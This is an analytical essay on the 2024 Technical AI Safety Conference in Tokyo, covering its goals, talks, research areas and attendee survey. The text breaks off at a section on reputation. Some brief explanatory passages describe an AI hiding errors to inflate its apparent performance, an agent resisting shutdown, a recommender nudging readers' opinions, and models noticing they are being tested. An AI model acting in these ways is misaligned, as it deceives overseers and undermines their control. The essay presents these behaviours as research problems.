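# The Technical AI Safety Conference 2024 in Tokyo and its organizers' assessment of it

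## Why the conference was held and what its four goals meant

The Technical AI Safety Conference 2024 (TAIS 2024) was a free academic conference held in Tokyo on 5 and 6 April 2024. AI Safety Tokyo, a mostly English-language study group, ran it with Noeon Research, an AI company headquartered in the city. The technology firm Reaktor Japan, the AI Industry Foundation and the Japanese non-profit AI Alignment Network (ALIGN) collaborated with them. About a hundred people came.

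In July 2024 AI Safety Tokyo published a write-up on the forum LessWrong, *We ran an AI safety conference in Tokyo*. The organizers named four goals, reported attendees' survey responses, and concluded that they had "certainly achieved" three of the goals, while the fourth remained to be seen. The conference was small, but enough has happened since to check both its goals and the organizers' verdict. It can also be compared with a similar conference held in Tokyo a year earlier, whose hosts published a frank account of what went wrong.

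Technical AI safety is research on methods for making AI systems understandable, controllable and reliably harmless. Researchers might try to work out which computation inside a neural network produces a given answer, or how a person can supervise a system that is better at the job than they are. Laws and policies about AI belong to a neighbouring field, AI governance. Much of the technical work is called "alignment". In *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan*, Takahashi (2024) used an international scientific report's definition of alignment as getting an AI system's goals and behaviour to match its developer's values and intentions.

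Field-building aims to bring more people, skills and institutions into a research field, and conferences are a common way to do it. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explained the reasoning behind a $72,827 grant to the earlier Tokyo conference in *April 2023*, a payout report of the Long-Term Future Fund. Caleb Parikh, who evaluated the grant, knew of very little safety outreach to strong academic communities in Asia. He hoped the event would draw talented AI researchers into safety and start collaborations between them and people already in the field. This takes time, because a researcher has to encounter the subject, then change what they work on, then produce something useful. A survey sent out after a conference can measure only the first of these steps.

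### The Japanese scene before April 2024

Japan began discussing AI policy early. Takahashi, who chairs ALIGN, traced the discussion from academic meetings in about 2015, through draft research guidelines from a government ministry in 2017, to the Hiroshima AI Process of 2023, in which the G7 countries agreed on principles and a code of conduct for AI developers. Most of the discussion concerned present harms such as bias, privacy and copyright. He said that risks from more capable future systems had received little attention and that few Japanese researchers worked on alignment. He called this a missed opportunity, since Japan has many researchers and is the only Asian member of the G7.

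Blaine William Rogers, a machine-learning engineer who had worked for a European self-driving-car startup, founded AI Safety Tokyo in January 2023. He described its first year in AI Safety Tokyo's application for retrospective funding on the site Manifund. His aim was to build a safety community in the city "from zero", and his highest hope was a hub for the whole of Asia. (Zero is a slight exaggeration. Koskinen, in *Case for funding AI safety in Japan*, dates the country's first safety gatherings to 2018, though he agrees that they became much more regular after the group appeared.)

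The group's main activity was a weekly *benkyoukai*, or study group, which met 47 times in the first year with 4 to 13 people at each meeting and 7 on average. Fifty-two people came, 31 of them more than once, from companies such as Google and Rakuten, the University of Tokyo, the national research institute RIKEN, and similar institutions. Rogers paid the costs himself. By his count, the group had drawn at least four mid-career academics and professionals into serious involvement. One was working closely with ALIGN, one was looking into a move to safety research, one was seeking engineering jobs on the safety teams of large AI laboratories, and one was starting an organization to share safety practices among companies. These career changes were mostly still plans. Rogers was using this record to ask for money, so it deserves some caution, though the attendance figures are modest enough to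 be believable.

The group, which drew seven people to an ordinary meeting, set out to run an international conference with a partner that had money, Noeon Research. Noeon's company profile on the jobs site TokyoDev describes a startup of about 30 people that is building an AI system with "general capabilities". The software is designed to turn a problem stated in ordinary language into an explicit graph of concepts and relations, which a solver then works on. The company says that people can inspect and reverse every step, and it presents this legibility as its approach to safety.

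Noeon both organized and sponsored the conference, and the two hosts were closely connected. AI Safety Tokyo's undated web page *自己紹介* ("self-introduction") lists Rogers as Noeon's research communications officer. The same list of members and guests includes Noeon's chief executive, Andrei Krutikov, and the employee who handles Noeon's recruitment.

Two more institutions had appeared by the time the conference opened. ALIGN dates from 2023, according to Takahashi's abstract in OIST's *WCCI 2024 Open Forum on AI Governance* (2024), the programme of a public forum in Yokohama. Rogers described it as a Japanese funding organization that grew out of the earlier Tokyo conference. Takahashi described a wider role that covered research, community-building and public outreach, and in June 2024 he said it had about 100 active online members.

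The other newcomer was the Japan AI Safety Institute, which the government established in February 2024, about seven weeks before TAIS 2024. J-AISI (2025) presents the institute as a sequel to the Hiroshima process and to the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. According to J-AISI (2026), its roles are to support the government with evaluation methods and standards, to act as a hub for safety work in Japan, and to help build international consensus. An institute like this gives AI safety official standing, but it does not by itself produce technical safety researchers, and the conference organizers wanted to fill that gap.

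### What JAC 2023 had shown

The earlier conference, the Japan AI Alignment Conference (JAC 2023), took place in Tokyo on 11 and 12 March 2023. Its hosts were Conjecture, an AI company, and Araya, a Japanese AI company whose chief executive, Ryota Kanai, later co-founded ALIGN. According to the Japan Alignment Conference's *Event details*, safety research in Japan and in the West had developed mostly independently, and the hosts wanted to bring the two together. Conjecture announced that Japanese researchers would learn about the problem of controlling AI, while Western researchers would be introduced to different ideas about safety.

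Conjecture's *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem* counts 65 participants: 21 from the West, 27 from Japan and 17 online. In a survey, 91% of respondents said they would recommend the conference to a friend, and nearly all the Japanese respondents said they knew more about alignment than before. Western participants tended to find it less helpful, and one found it no help at all. Much of the programme was spent explaining alignment to a new audience, and there were no small groups for technically advanced participants. Conjecture thought that people who already knew the subject had probably made no progress in their research ideas. So 91% of respondents could recommend the event even if it did very little for one of the two groups it was meant to serve, which is a reason to distrust overall satisfaction figures for any conference with a mixed audience.

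Language was one barrier. Everyone spoke English, but not with equal ease, and participants spent a good deal of time discussing how badly the word "alignment" translates into Japanese. The other barrier was a difference in outlook. Conjecture thought Japanese participants were more optimistic about technology, and that ideas with Buddhist and Shinto roots led some of them to expect a superintelligent machine to be conscious and well-disposed by default. A senior RIKEN researcher told the conference that controlling a superintelligence was obviously impossible but living alongside one seemed possible.

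That is a broad cultural claim to base on a two-day meeting, and there are other explanations. In the LessWrong discussion of Kadoi's *How can we promote AI alignment in Japan*, a lawyer who was a founding member of AI Safety Tokyo blamed the way safety advocates argue. He said they tend to reason abstractly from a small probability of one very specific disaster to a need for urgent prevention. He thought Japanese audiences would respond better to an argument from context, namely that social disruption is very likely, so it is urgent to find out more. He conceded that this claim needed much more support. If he was right, showing people concrete research might work better than making the general case for concern.

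Conjecture ended its postmortem by describing two worlds that would both fit the evidence so far. In "World A", a few bright students and companies in Japan now talk about alignment, but the talk may not grow and may never contribute ideas to the field. In "World B", the first conversations grow into a community that makes valuable contributions. An online chat group had nearly 150 members, some participants had begun translating texts, and Araya had hired at least one researcher to work on alignment full-time, but these early signs could appear in either world. Conjecture thought further conferences would be useful in World B and probably not worth its own time in World A, and it was unsure that it was the right host in either case. Other people organized TAIS 2024, in effect betting that World B was achievable.

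### The four goals

The July 2024 write-up gives the goals in this order:

1. to show Japanese researchers new to the field how people do technical safety research;
2. to share ideas among established technical safety researchers;
3. to give AI Safety Tokyo and Noeon Research a good international reputation;
4. to establish a "Schelling conference" for people working in technical safety.

Goal 1 concerns only Japanese researchers who were new to AI safety. A count of newcomers alone can't show whether it was met, because that count could include, for example, a foreign software engineer living in Tokyo. At a minimum, success means that these researchers came and could follow what was presented. Attendance data and attendees' own reports of how hard the talks were can show this. On a more demanding reading, some of them must also have gone on to work on AI safety, and the evidence would be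 papers, projects and job changes a year or more later.

Goal 2 is easy to meet if it only requires experts to give talks to other experts. A better test, suggested by JAC 2023, is whether people who already knew the subject left with ideas they would not otherwise have had and thought the trip was worth the time away from their research. Speakers can report on that directly. New collaborations are stronger evidence, provided they lead to research.

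These two goals compete for time in the programme. Introductory talks help newcomers but waste specialists' time, and newcomers may not follow specialist talks. At JAC 2023, newcomers found the introduction to alignment too quick and too technical, while veterans felt that too much of the programme was for beginners. AI Safety Tokyo cited this feedback as a reason to make sure that even the most experienced attendees got something out of TAIS 2024. Goal 1 is worded as a demonstration of research practice, which eases the conflict somewhat. A real research talk can show newcomers how research is done and tell specialists something new, though the newcomers may not understand it.

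In *Announcing TAIS 2024*, AI Safety Tokyo also promised foreign experts access to Japanese specialists whom researchers abroad often overlook, in areas such as artificial life, consciousness and singular learning theory (a mathematical account of how models like neural networks learn). Foreign experts would not get this access at a conference in London or San Francisco, and the Japanese participants would teach as well as learn. The plan depended on those specialists attending, but they had no particular reason to think of their work as AI safety. AI Safety Tokyo's call for submissions therefore made a special appeal to artificial-life researchers who would not otherwise have considered the conference.

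The organizers made it easy to take part. Entry was free but limited to 150 people. Authors could submit a full paper or an extended abstract by 31 January 2024, and would hear back by 29 February, five weeks before the conference. Noeon paid for travel and accommodation for authors whose presentations were accepted. AI Safety Tokyo's event page, *TAIS 2024*, was available in English and Japanese, and the local effective altruism group did the translation.

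Goal 3 differs from the others because it concerns the hosts. A good reputation can help the field by making it easier for a group to attract speakers and money, but it can also help a company hire. Parikh had faced the same issue with JAC 2023, when he had reservations about Conjecture and was unsure whether the conference would increase the company's influence in ways that would concern him. Praise from attendees is weak evidence of reputation, since they had already decided to come. Support from outsiders would be stronger evidence, such as a funder paying for the next conference or an established institution agreeing to co-host it.

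Goal 4 takes its name from the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked how people who cannot communicate still manage to choose the same meeting place. Each goes where they expect the others to go. Researchers likewise attend a Schelling conference because they expect their colleagues to be there, and no event can acquire that status the first time it runs. The evidence would be a continuing series that researchers plan their year around and attend on their own initiative. The 2024 conference was free and paid its presenters' travel, so a full room would show that the offer was attractive, but would be weaker evidence that people would come at their own expense.

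Only goal 1 mentions Japan. None of the four goals includes building a lasting community of Japanese safety researchers, which World B would require, although the organizers clearly wanted one. AI Safety Tokyo's *Tokyo AI Safety 2025 call for papers* (2024) appealed to authors who wanted to help with "building safety research capacity in Japan". As written, though, the organizers could meet goal 4 in another country, and the series moved to Oxford in 2026.

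## The programme: speakers, research areas and recorded talks

TAIS 2024 took place on a Friday and Saturday at Plaza Heisei, a conference venue in Odaiba on Tokyo's waterfront. It was an English-language lecture series with 18 talks by 19 speakers and a research poster session. *We ran an AI safety conference in Tokyo. It went really well*, the organizers' July 2024 write-up, describes the conference as "non-archival", meaning that it published no proceedings and authors could still submit the same work elsewhere. This made it easier for researchers to show unfinished work, but the talks survive mainly as videos.

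The organizers counted 105 in-person attendees, including the speakers, so the audience was about 86. The conference had room for 150.

Around 400 different viewers watched the livestream, but never more than 18 at once. The programme ran from nine to five on both days. If 18 people had been watching throughout those 16 hours, the average would have been about 43 minutes per viewer. The true average must have been lower, so a typical online viewer probably watched one talk or part of one. The time difference probably reduced the audience, since nine in the morning in Tokyo was one in the morning in London. The stream made many people briefly aware of the conference, but its audience was not comparable to the one in the hall.

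### Speakers and recordings

The organizers' write-up named nine of the 19 speakers. Two worked at large AI developers: Hoagy Cunningham at Anthropic and Noah Y. Siegel at Google DeepMind. Dan Hendrycks came from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and Scott Emmons from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Jesse Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden were from Timaeus, a research organization founded six months earlier with four people and a budget of $145,000. James Fox was at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a research centre that another speaker, Ryan Kidd, had co-founded. Kidd also co-directed MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers.

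Manuel Baltieri was the only one of the nine from a Japanese organization, Araya, which had co-hosted JAC 2023. Hendrycks also had a connection to Japan, as Takahashi was listing him as an external adviser to ALIGN by June 2024.

AI Safety Tokyo put recordings of the talks on its YouTube channel. Kidd's talk, "Insights from two years of AI safety field-building at MATS", opened the ten o'clock slot on the first morning, and its recording lasts 28 minutes. According to the abstract from the conference site, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Ryan Kidd*, MATS had supported 213 trainee researchers and 47 mentors in five seasonal programmes since early 2022, and its alumni had joined nearly every major AI safety organization. Kidd promised to explain what MATS had learned about choosing and developing research talent.

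Kidd's talk was about how people enter the field, so it belonged to none of the conference's six research areas. It was probably one of the more useful talks for a Japanese researcher wondering how to start. It also led to at least one further contact. In a later talk to ALIGN, *Ryan Kidd on AI safety fieldbuilding*, Kidd said he had been pleased to meet the network's representatives at the conference. He dates this second talk, ten weeks after the first, to 13 June 2024 in *Talks & Presentations*.

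### The six research areas

The organizers listed six research areas, three of them as main headings. Mechanistic interpretability included developmental interpretability, agent foundations included causal incentives and artificial life, and scalable oversight had no subdivisions. The examples below illustrate these areas and do not describe the Tokyo talks.

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study what computation a trained neural network performs. A network's internal state is a long list of numbers called activations. Each number usually helps represent many unrelated things, so reading them one at a time explains little. One remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network trained to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few items from a very large dictionary. Many items match a recognizable concept, such as a city or a programming language, and researchers can switch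 an item on or off to see how the original network's output changes. Cunningham was lead author on a 2023 paper that applied the method to language models.

By the end of 2024 the method had become "a big focus" of the area, according to Nanda (2024) in *Sparse Autoencoders*, a talk on how well it works and where it fails. A year later, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued for methods that researchers can test on concrete safety tasks. He pointed to Anthropic's work on whether a model notices that it is being tested, where simply steering the activations had worked better than more complex techniques. People who learned about the subject in Tokyo in April 2024 therefore did so when its goals were more ambitious.

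Developmental interpretability studies how a network's internal structure forms during training. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023), which van Wingerden co-authored, set out the research agenda nine months before the conference. The agenda draws on singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed over several decades. Topos Institute (2023) announced a two-week summit on the theory and alignment for June 2023, including a week of introductory tutorials, so foreign safety researchers were already studying Watanabe's work when TAIS 2024 advertised it.

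The theory addresses why large neural networks often do well on new data, even though classical statistics predicts that a model with billions of adjustable parameters will memorize its training data and do badly on anything new. Hoogland gave an informal account of Watanabe's answer in a 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*. Training is a search for parameter settings with a low loss, meaning a low error on the data. Many changes to a neural network's parameters leave its behaviour the same, so the best settings are not isolated points. For a good solution, the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within a small tolerance ε of the solution's loss shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε shrinks. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and a low λ means that the solution occupies a large volume and is, in this sense, simple.

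After n training examples, the theory ranks regions of parameter space by their free energy, which is approximately

F = nL + λ log n,

where L is the average loss at the best point in the region. An idealized learner favours the region with the lowest F. In the classical formula, half the number of parameters stands in place of λ, which is why large models look hopeless there.

Suppose one region has a loss of 0.11 and a λ of 2, while another has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 10. With a thousand examples, the learner selects the first region because its simplicity outweighs its slightly higher error. The two are tied at about 7,100 examples, and beyond that the learner selects the second region, which is more accurate but more complex. The switch is abrupt, like water freezing. Developmental interpretability researchers look for such transitions because a model might acquire a new ability, possibly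 a dangerous one, when one occurs.

The formula describes an ideal Bayesian learner, but engineers train real networks by a different procedure, so experiments are needed to test whether it applies to them. The results have been encouraging. By early 2025, Timaeus reported that small language models learn in distinct stages, and that estimates of λ can reveal the boundaries between stages even when the loss curve doesn't show them. The group had also extended the estimates to models with billions of parameters. It acknowledged that it had only recently become able to apply this work directly to safety, and it was starting two such projects with Britain's AI Security Institute.

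Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. Some proposals use weaker AI systems to help people oversee stronger ones. The difficulty is easiest to see in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people compare a system's outputs and developers train it to produce the kind they prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Emmons co-wrote, examines what happens when these people see only part of what the system does. It proves that under certain conditions the training must go wrong in at least one of two ways. In "deceptive inflation", the system makes its performance look better than it was, as a coding assistant might by hiding error messages. In "overjustification", it wastes effort on making its good work visible. The proof assumes that evaluators choose according to a particular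 mathematical model of human judgement, but the basic problem does not seem to depend on the details.

Agent foundations is the most theoretical of the areas. Its researchers try to define an intelligent agent mathematically and ask whether someone could design one that is provably safe. One standard example is the shutdown problem. A system built to achieve a goal generally has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. But if it is rewarded for being switched off, it may try to bring about its own shutdown. Researchers want a design that leaves the decision to people and gives the system no reason to influence it.

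Work on causal incentives approaches similar questions with diagrams. The researcher draws an arrow from each variable to whatever it affects, marks which variable the AI system chooses and which one it is trying to maximize, and then works out what the system would gain by knowing or controlling. Everitt, Fox and colleagues pointed out in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that this has the advantage of letting a person predict behaviour without fully understanding the system's inner workings. Take a system that recommends news articles and maximizes clicks. Its recommendations affect readers' opinions, and their opinions affect what they click, so the diagram shows that the system has an incentive to change what people think, although nobody asked it to. A designer could remove the incentive by scoring recommendations against the opinions readers held at the start. The method requires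 a correct diagram, and drawing one requires knowing which parts of a situation are agents. *Discovering Agents* (2023), a paper listed by the Causal Incentives Working Group, offers a causal definition of agency for this purpose.

Artificial life, or ALIFE, is the study of lifelike behaviour in artificial systems, most often computer simulations. In a cellular automaton, for instance, each cell on a grid switches on or off according to the state of its neighbours. Some of these rules produce patterns that hold together and travel across the grid, though each rule only specifies how a single cell changes. The interesting question for AI safety is when such a pattern begins to count as an agent with goals, and whether an observer could tell.

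### Submissions and the prize-winning posters

Anyone could submit work, and the organizers received 25 submissions. They judged 19 relevant, offering talks for five and posters for the other 14. Only seven posters appeared, two of them without their presenters.

The organizers selected submissions mainly for relevance and accepted three-quarters of them. It is more surprising that half the posters were not presented, since Noeon was paying presenters' travel costs. The organizers did not explain why, but five weeks' notice may have been too short for some authors to arrange a trip to Japan. Two of the seven remaining posters shared the prize.

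Fazl Barez, whose name the write-up spells "Berez", presented *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, a paper he wrote with Michelle Lo and Shay Cohen. He spoke again at TAIS 2026. The paper examines a possible safety measure, deleting the neurons that encode an unwanted concept. The researchers did this to small language models, using harmless concepts such as place names, then trained the models further and tracked which neurons came to respond to the concept. The models quickly recovered their performance. Some of the lost concept reappeared in earlier layers and some moved into neurons that already handled related meanings, so deleting the original neurons had not removed the models' ability to relearn it.

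Later research, using newer removal methods and larger models, has largely supported that warning. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained models on some of the facts that developers had supposedly removed. The models then recovered 88% of their original accuracy on other removed facts that were not included in the retraining. Never teaching the material seems to work better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text about biological weapons out of the training data, and the resulting models withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on such text. This approach is expensive because it requires training a model from scratch.

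Alex Spies shared the prize for work on maze-solving transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Michael Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on mazes given only as text, without pictures. Each maze was a list of which squares connect, followed by a start and a finish, and the network had to write out the path. The researchers found that a simple linear formula could recover the entire layout from the network's activations at a single position in the text, so the network had assembled the scattered connections into something like a map.

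This kind of result shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024), Spies and colleagues tested whether it does. They used sparse autoencoders to isolate the features that represented individual connections, altered those features, and found that the network's chosen path changed accordingly. Adding a connection worked more reliably than removing one. The follow-up provides much stronger evidence for the map, although a toy maze solver is far simpler than a commercial language model.

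### How much Japanese research the programme showed

The programme gave uneven coverage to the Japanese specialities that AI Safety Tokyo had advertised, which also included collective or emergent behaviour.

The conference covered singular learning theory through developmental interpretability, but the named speakers who worked on it, Hoogland and van Wingerden, came from a foreign organization. Watanabe is not among the nine speakers in the write-up. He was certainly interested in the theory's connection to AI alignment. The Tokyo AI research centre RIKEN AIP (2024) recorded him speaking in the city on "Singular Learning Theory, Deep Learning, and AI Alignment" on 20 March, just over two weeks before TAIS 2024.

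Artificial life was one of the six areas, which suggests that the organizers' special appeal to its researchers had some effect. Talks in that area may also have covered emergent behaviour, an overlapping topic listed in the call for submissions, *Last call for submissions for TAIS 2024*. Consciousness was not among the six areas, but the organizers planned a 105-minute workshop on it for the following year, led by Ryota Kanai of Araya, according to *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2025*.

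Of the nine speakers the organizers named, only Baltieri came from a Japanese institution, though some of the ten they did not name may have been Japanese specialists.

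## What the survey shows about newcomers, speakers and Japanese participants

After the conference, the organizers surveyed attendees for feedback and based their assessment on the answers. In *We ran an AI safety conference in Tokyo. It went really well*, they reported 68 responses from in-person attendees and a response rate of 58%, but 68 is 65% of the 105 attendees they counted. They did not explain the mismatch, which is too small to affect anything below.

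Thirty-seven attendees did not answer the survey, and people who found the conference dull were probably less inclined to fill it in. The organizers acknowledged that respondents might not be representative. Speakers replied more often (15 of 19) than everyone else (53 of 86), so they are slightly overrepresented in the results.

### Newcomers

Of the 68 respondents, 26 described themselves as new to AI safety, 28 considered themselves part of the AI safety community, 20 worked for an AI safety organization and 13 had published AI safety research. Five of the newcomers also considered themselves part of the community, three already worked for a safety organization and one had published in the field.

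Satisfaction was high in every group, which the organizers admitted made the groups hard to compare. Newcomers gave the most varied answers. The only neutral responses came from newcomers, but they were also the most likely to be highly satisfied. This isn't surprising, because a free conference on an unfamiliar subject attracts some people who become interested in it and a few who don't.

Goal 1 was to show newcomers how people do safety research, so it matters whether they could follow the talks. The organizers reported that newcomers had no more or less trouble following them than respondents who worked for safety organizations or had published. Newcomers were also no more or less likely to meet a new research collaborator. The organizers took this to mean that a programme of specialist talks had served beginners about as well as experts, which JAC 2023 had not done.

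A survey this small could easily miss a large difference, though. About 45% of all respondents said they had met a new collaborator. Suppose newcomers and the 42 other respondents really had the same 45% chance of doing so. The two groups' results would still differ somewhat by luck, and the standard error of the difference is

√(0.45 × 0.55 × (1/26 + 1/42)) ≈ 0.124,

or 12.4 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, about 24 points. As a made-up example, if 9 newcomers and 22 of the others had met a collaborator, the rates would be 35% and 52%, and that gap would still be compatible with chance. Comparing newcomers with the 13 published researchers is even less informative, since the margin grows to about 33 points. So the organizers' finding means that no difference stood out. It does not show that newcomers did as well as everyone else.

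The result on understanding is a little more credible because answers to the same question did vary with language. Respondents with weaker English rated the talks as harder to follow, so the question was sensitive enough to reveal one barrier, and being new to the field may have been a smaller one. This is plausible because the talks covered six research areas, and a researcher who studies the insides of neural networks may find a talk on causal incentives nearly as hard to follow as a newcomer with good mathematics would. Newcomers may instead have overrated their understanding, since it is hard to notice what you have missed in a subject you don't know.

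### Speakers and other experienced researchers

Goal 2 was to share ideas among established researchers, who had got little out of JAC 2023, so the TAIS organizers asked their speakers whether taking part had been worth the effort of preparing and the opportunity cost. Thirteen of the 15 speakers who replied said yes to both. The organizers pointed out that speakers who thought the conference was a waste of time might not have bothered with the survey. They wrote that even if every speaker who didn't reply was unhappy, "at least 70%" had found it worthwhile. The correct figure is 13 of 19, or 68%, but the error is trivial and the result is still good under the harshest assumption.

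It is also much better than the response from experienced participants at JAC 2023, but the two groups were in different positions. Many of the JAC participants sat through explanations of a subject they already knew. The TAIS speakers presented their own work to an audience, which most researchers enjoy and which helps their careers. At least some of them also had their travel and accommodation paid, so the main cost to them was time. (JAC 2023 reimbursed some of its participants too.)

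Experienced researchers who came only to listen would provide a fairer comparison, but there can't have been many. Only 13 respondents had published AI safety research, while 15 speakers replied, so at least two of those speakers had not published in the field by their own account, perhaps because they came from a neighbouring subject such as artificial life. Most of the 13 published researchers may have been speakers. Adding everyone who worked for a safety organization brings the experienced group to 26, but some of these people were also speakers, and the opportunity-cost result covers only speakers.

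The organizers reported that everyone who answered the survey, including the speakers, had learned something new, though this is to be expected after 18 research talks. They had also expected the more prestigious speakers to get less out of the conference, but found no such trend. Only two of 15 speakers gave negative answers, so the survey could hardly have revealed one.

### New collaborators

About 31 people, or 45% of respondents, reported meeting a new research collaborator. That is a little over 29% of all attendees if nobody who skipped the survey met one. Each collaboration needs at least two people, so these 31 could make up as few as 16 pairs. Speakers were slightly more likely than other attendees to report meeting a collaborator.

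The organizers had hoped for more than 45%, but that seems high for a two-day lecture series. Respondents may have used "collaborator" to mean anyone from a co-author to someone with whom they had a promising conversation.

Participants with a higher h-index were much less likely to report a new collaborator. The h-index, defined in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output* (Hirsch, 2005), measures a researcher's output by the number of papers they have written and how often each is cited. A researcher with an h-index of 10 has written ten papers that have each been cited at least ten times. The index can rise but rarely falls, so it partly reflects the length of a career.

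The new connections seem to have been mostly among junior people. Senior researchers may already know the people they want to work with, have less time for new projects, or be stricter about whom they call a collaborator. Connections among junior people are fine for field-building but less useful for goal 2, which was about established researchers. The h-index is only a rough guide to who is established in AI safety, because the field is young and its researchers publish some of their work on forums, where it adds little to their citation counts.

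Meeting a possible collaborator also may not lead to research, and even a successful collaboration can take years to produce a paper. *Engineering serendipity* (Lane, Ganguli and colleagues, 2020) describes how the cell biologist William Earnshaw happened to hear a talk at a conference in 2013 and approached the two speakers afterwards. Their three laboratories published a joint paper five years later, in 2018.

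A field experiment at a medical research symposium in 2012 gives a better idea of the usual odds. The experimenters randomly assigned scientists to rooms where they discussed their ideas in structured 90-minute sessions. *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, 2017) estimated that the sessions raised the chance that a given pair would apply for a grant together from 0.16% to 0.28%. That is a 75% increase, but only about one extra joint application for every 830 pairs.

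Lane and colleagues then followed the same scientists' publications for six years. They estimate that pairs who had talked to each other and shared some interests went on to write 1.2 more papers together, while pairs from the same field wrote about one fewer. They suggest that people in the same field may see each other as competitors. If this carries over to AI safety, the most valuable meetings in Tokyo were between people from different fields who shared a question, such as an artificial-life researcher and someone who studies agency in neural networks. The organizers had advertised access to Japanese specialists to encourage such meetings.

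The organizers conceded in July 2024 that it was too early to tell whether the reported collaborations would lead to important research. In a 2025 progress report on Manifund, AI Safety Tokyo credited TAIS 2024 and TAIS 2025 with connecting new safety researchers at Japanese institutions, such as the University of Tokyo and RIKEN, with established researchers in the West. The report does not include the number of projects or papers that resulted.

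### Requests for more networking

When the organizers asked what the next conference should have more of, 60% of respondents chose structured networking, 40% chose unstructured networking and 30% chose lectures. (Respondents could evidently choose more than one.) One attendee called the conversations and the people "by far the most useful part". Another wanted an extra day or two for informal meetings. Participants at JAC 2023 also rated networking the most valuable part of their conference, and Conjecture concluded afterwards that well-run small groups would have been more useful than its large closing discussions.

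There is good evidence that structured sessions help people form collaborations. In *Catalyzing collaborations*, Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues (2021) studied four Scialog conferences, three-day meetings of about 60 scientists, most of them early in their careers. The organizers assign participants to discussion groups, and at the end participants form teams and write research proposals, some of which win funding. Pairs who had not known each other beforehand were 8.7 times as likely to collaborate if they had shared a session of three or four people.

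This could mean that the organizers were good at grouping people who would have found each other anyway. To check, Zajdela and colleagues compared one conference's timetable with 2,500 alternatives that had scored about as well in the scheduling software. The pairs who ended up collaborating had spent more time together than they would have under more than 99% of the alternatives. That is hard to explain unless the meetings helped to create the teams.

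More recent work on the same conferences suggests that bringing all the potential members of a team together at once helps the team form. Zajdela and Landry (2026), in *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation*, looked at teams of three. Half an hour of discussion among all three people was associated with a 22-fold increase in the odds that they would form a team, compared with a 2.4-fold increase for the same amount of interaction between only two of them. These figures are correlations, as Zajdela and Landry acknowledge.

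Unlike participants at TAIS 2024, Scialog participants came to form teams and could win money by doing so. More teams don't necessarily mean better research, either. In the 2021 study, the time people had spent together made no significant difference to whether their proposal won funding. But small assigned groups cost almost nothing to arrange, and most respondents in Tokyo were asking for something similar.

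In 2025, the organizers replaced the two-day lecture series with a single afternoon and an evening social. *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2025* describes one talk, two long workshops and a 45-minute networking lunch, followed by a three-hour social for 80 people. AI Safety Tokyo planned to present most accepted papers as posters. Attendees had fewer lectures and more chances to talk, but the lunch and social were unstructured networking, which fewer respondents had requested. The workshops may have provided some structured networking, depending on how much their leaders had people work in small groups.

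### Japanese participants

About 20% of attendees were native Japanese speakers, which would be 21 people at the conference, or 14 of the respondents. Most attendees lived in Japan, but most were not Japanese nationals.

The organizers had considered simultaneous interpretation into Japanese but found it too expensive, and they worried that Japanese attendees would struggle to keep up. The survey results reassured them, since 80% of attendees spoke technical English and language ability made little difference to satisfaction, though people with weaker English found the talks harder. About 45% spoke at least conversational Japanese, and the organizers inferred that anyone who got little from the talks probably got enough from the networking.

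That may be right, but only about 14 respondents lacked technical English. The people an English-language conference served worst probably did not attend, so the survey would have missed them.

Few Japanese speakers came, although the organizers had translated their website, press releases and official communications into Japanese and had written directly to many Japanese universities and media outlets. The organizers suggested that Japanese speakers who would not have enjoyed a conference in English may have chosen not to attend. Their other explanation was that AI safety is much more popular in the West, so there might be more interest among migrants than among Japanese nationals, even though migrants make up only about 2% of Japan's population.

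If at least 53 attendees lived in Japan and about 21 of them were Japanese, at least 32 were foreign residents. Per head of population, foreign residents were then about 75 times as likely to attend as Japanese people. A difference in interest would have to be enormous to explain a gap this large alone. Part of it must come from the kind of foreigners who live in Tokyo, many of whom are engineers and academics, and part from how they heard about the conference, since AI Safety Tokyo is a mostly English-language group. There was also some demand for the subject in Japanese. Masayuki Nagai, a member of AI Safety Tokyo, was already running an online alignment study group in the language.

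JAC 2023 suggests another explanation, because it was also in English but 27 of its 48 in-person participants came from Japan. Araya, the Japanese co-host, handled the Japanese invitations, and the hosts approached RIKEN, Keio University and the University of Tokyo, among others. The comparison is loose, since "from Japan" could include foreign residents. Even so, a personal invitation from a Japanese institution may bring in researchers who would ignore a translated website.

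The low turnout matters most for goal 1, which concerned researchers who were both Japanese and new to the field. The organizers reported results for newcomers and by language, but not for people in both groups. The respondents included 26 newcomers and about 14 native Japanese speakers, so anywhere from zero to 14 people could have been both. If native speakers were as common among newcomers as among all respondents, about five people were both, and some of them may not have been researchers.

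The organizers may have used "Japanese researchers" more loosely to mean anyone doing research in Japan, which would include more attendees. Under either definition, they could have settled the matter by reporting how many newcomers were in the group they meant and how well those newcomers had followed the talks.

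## Reputation, a regular meeting place and a lasting Japanese community

Goal 3 was to gain a good international reputation for AI Safety Tokyo and Noeon Research. The organizers said they had certainly achieved this, but they reported no measure of it, so the evidence has to come from outsiders, especially from what those outsiders did after the conference.

### The hosts' reputation

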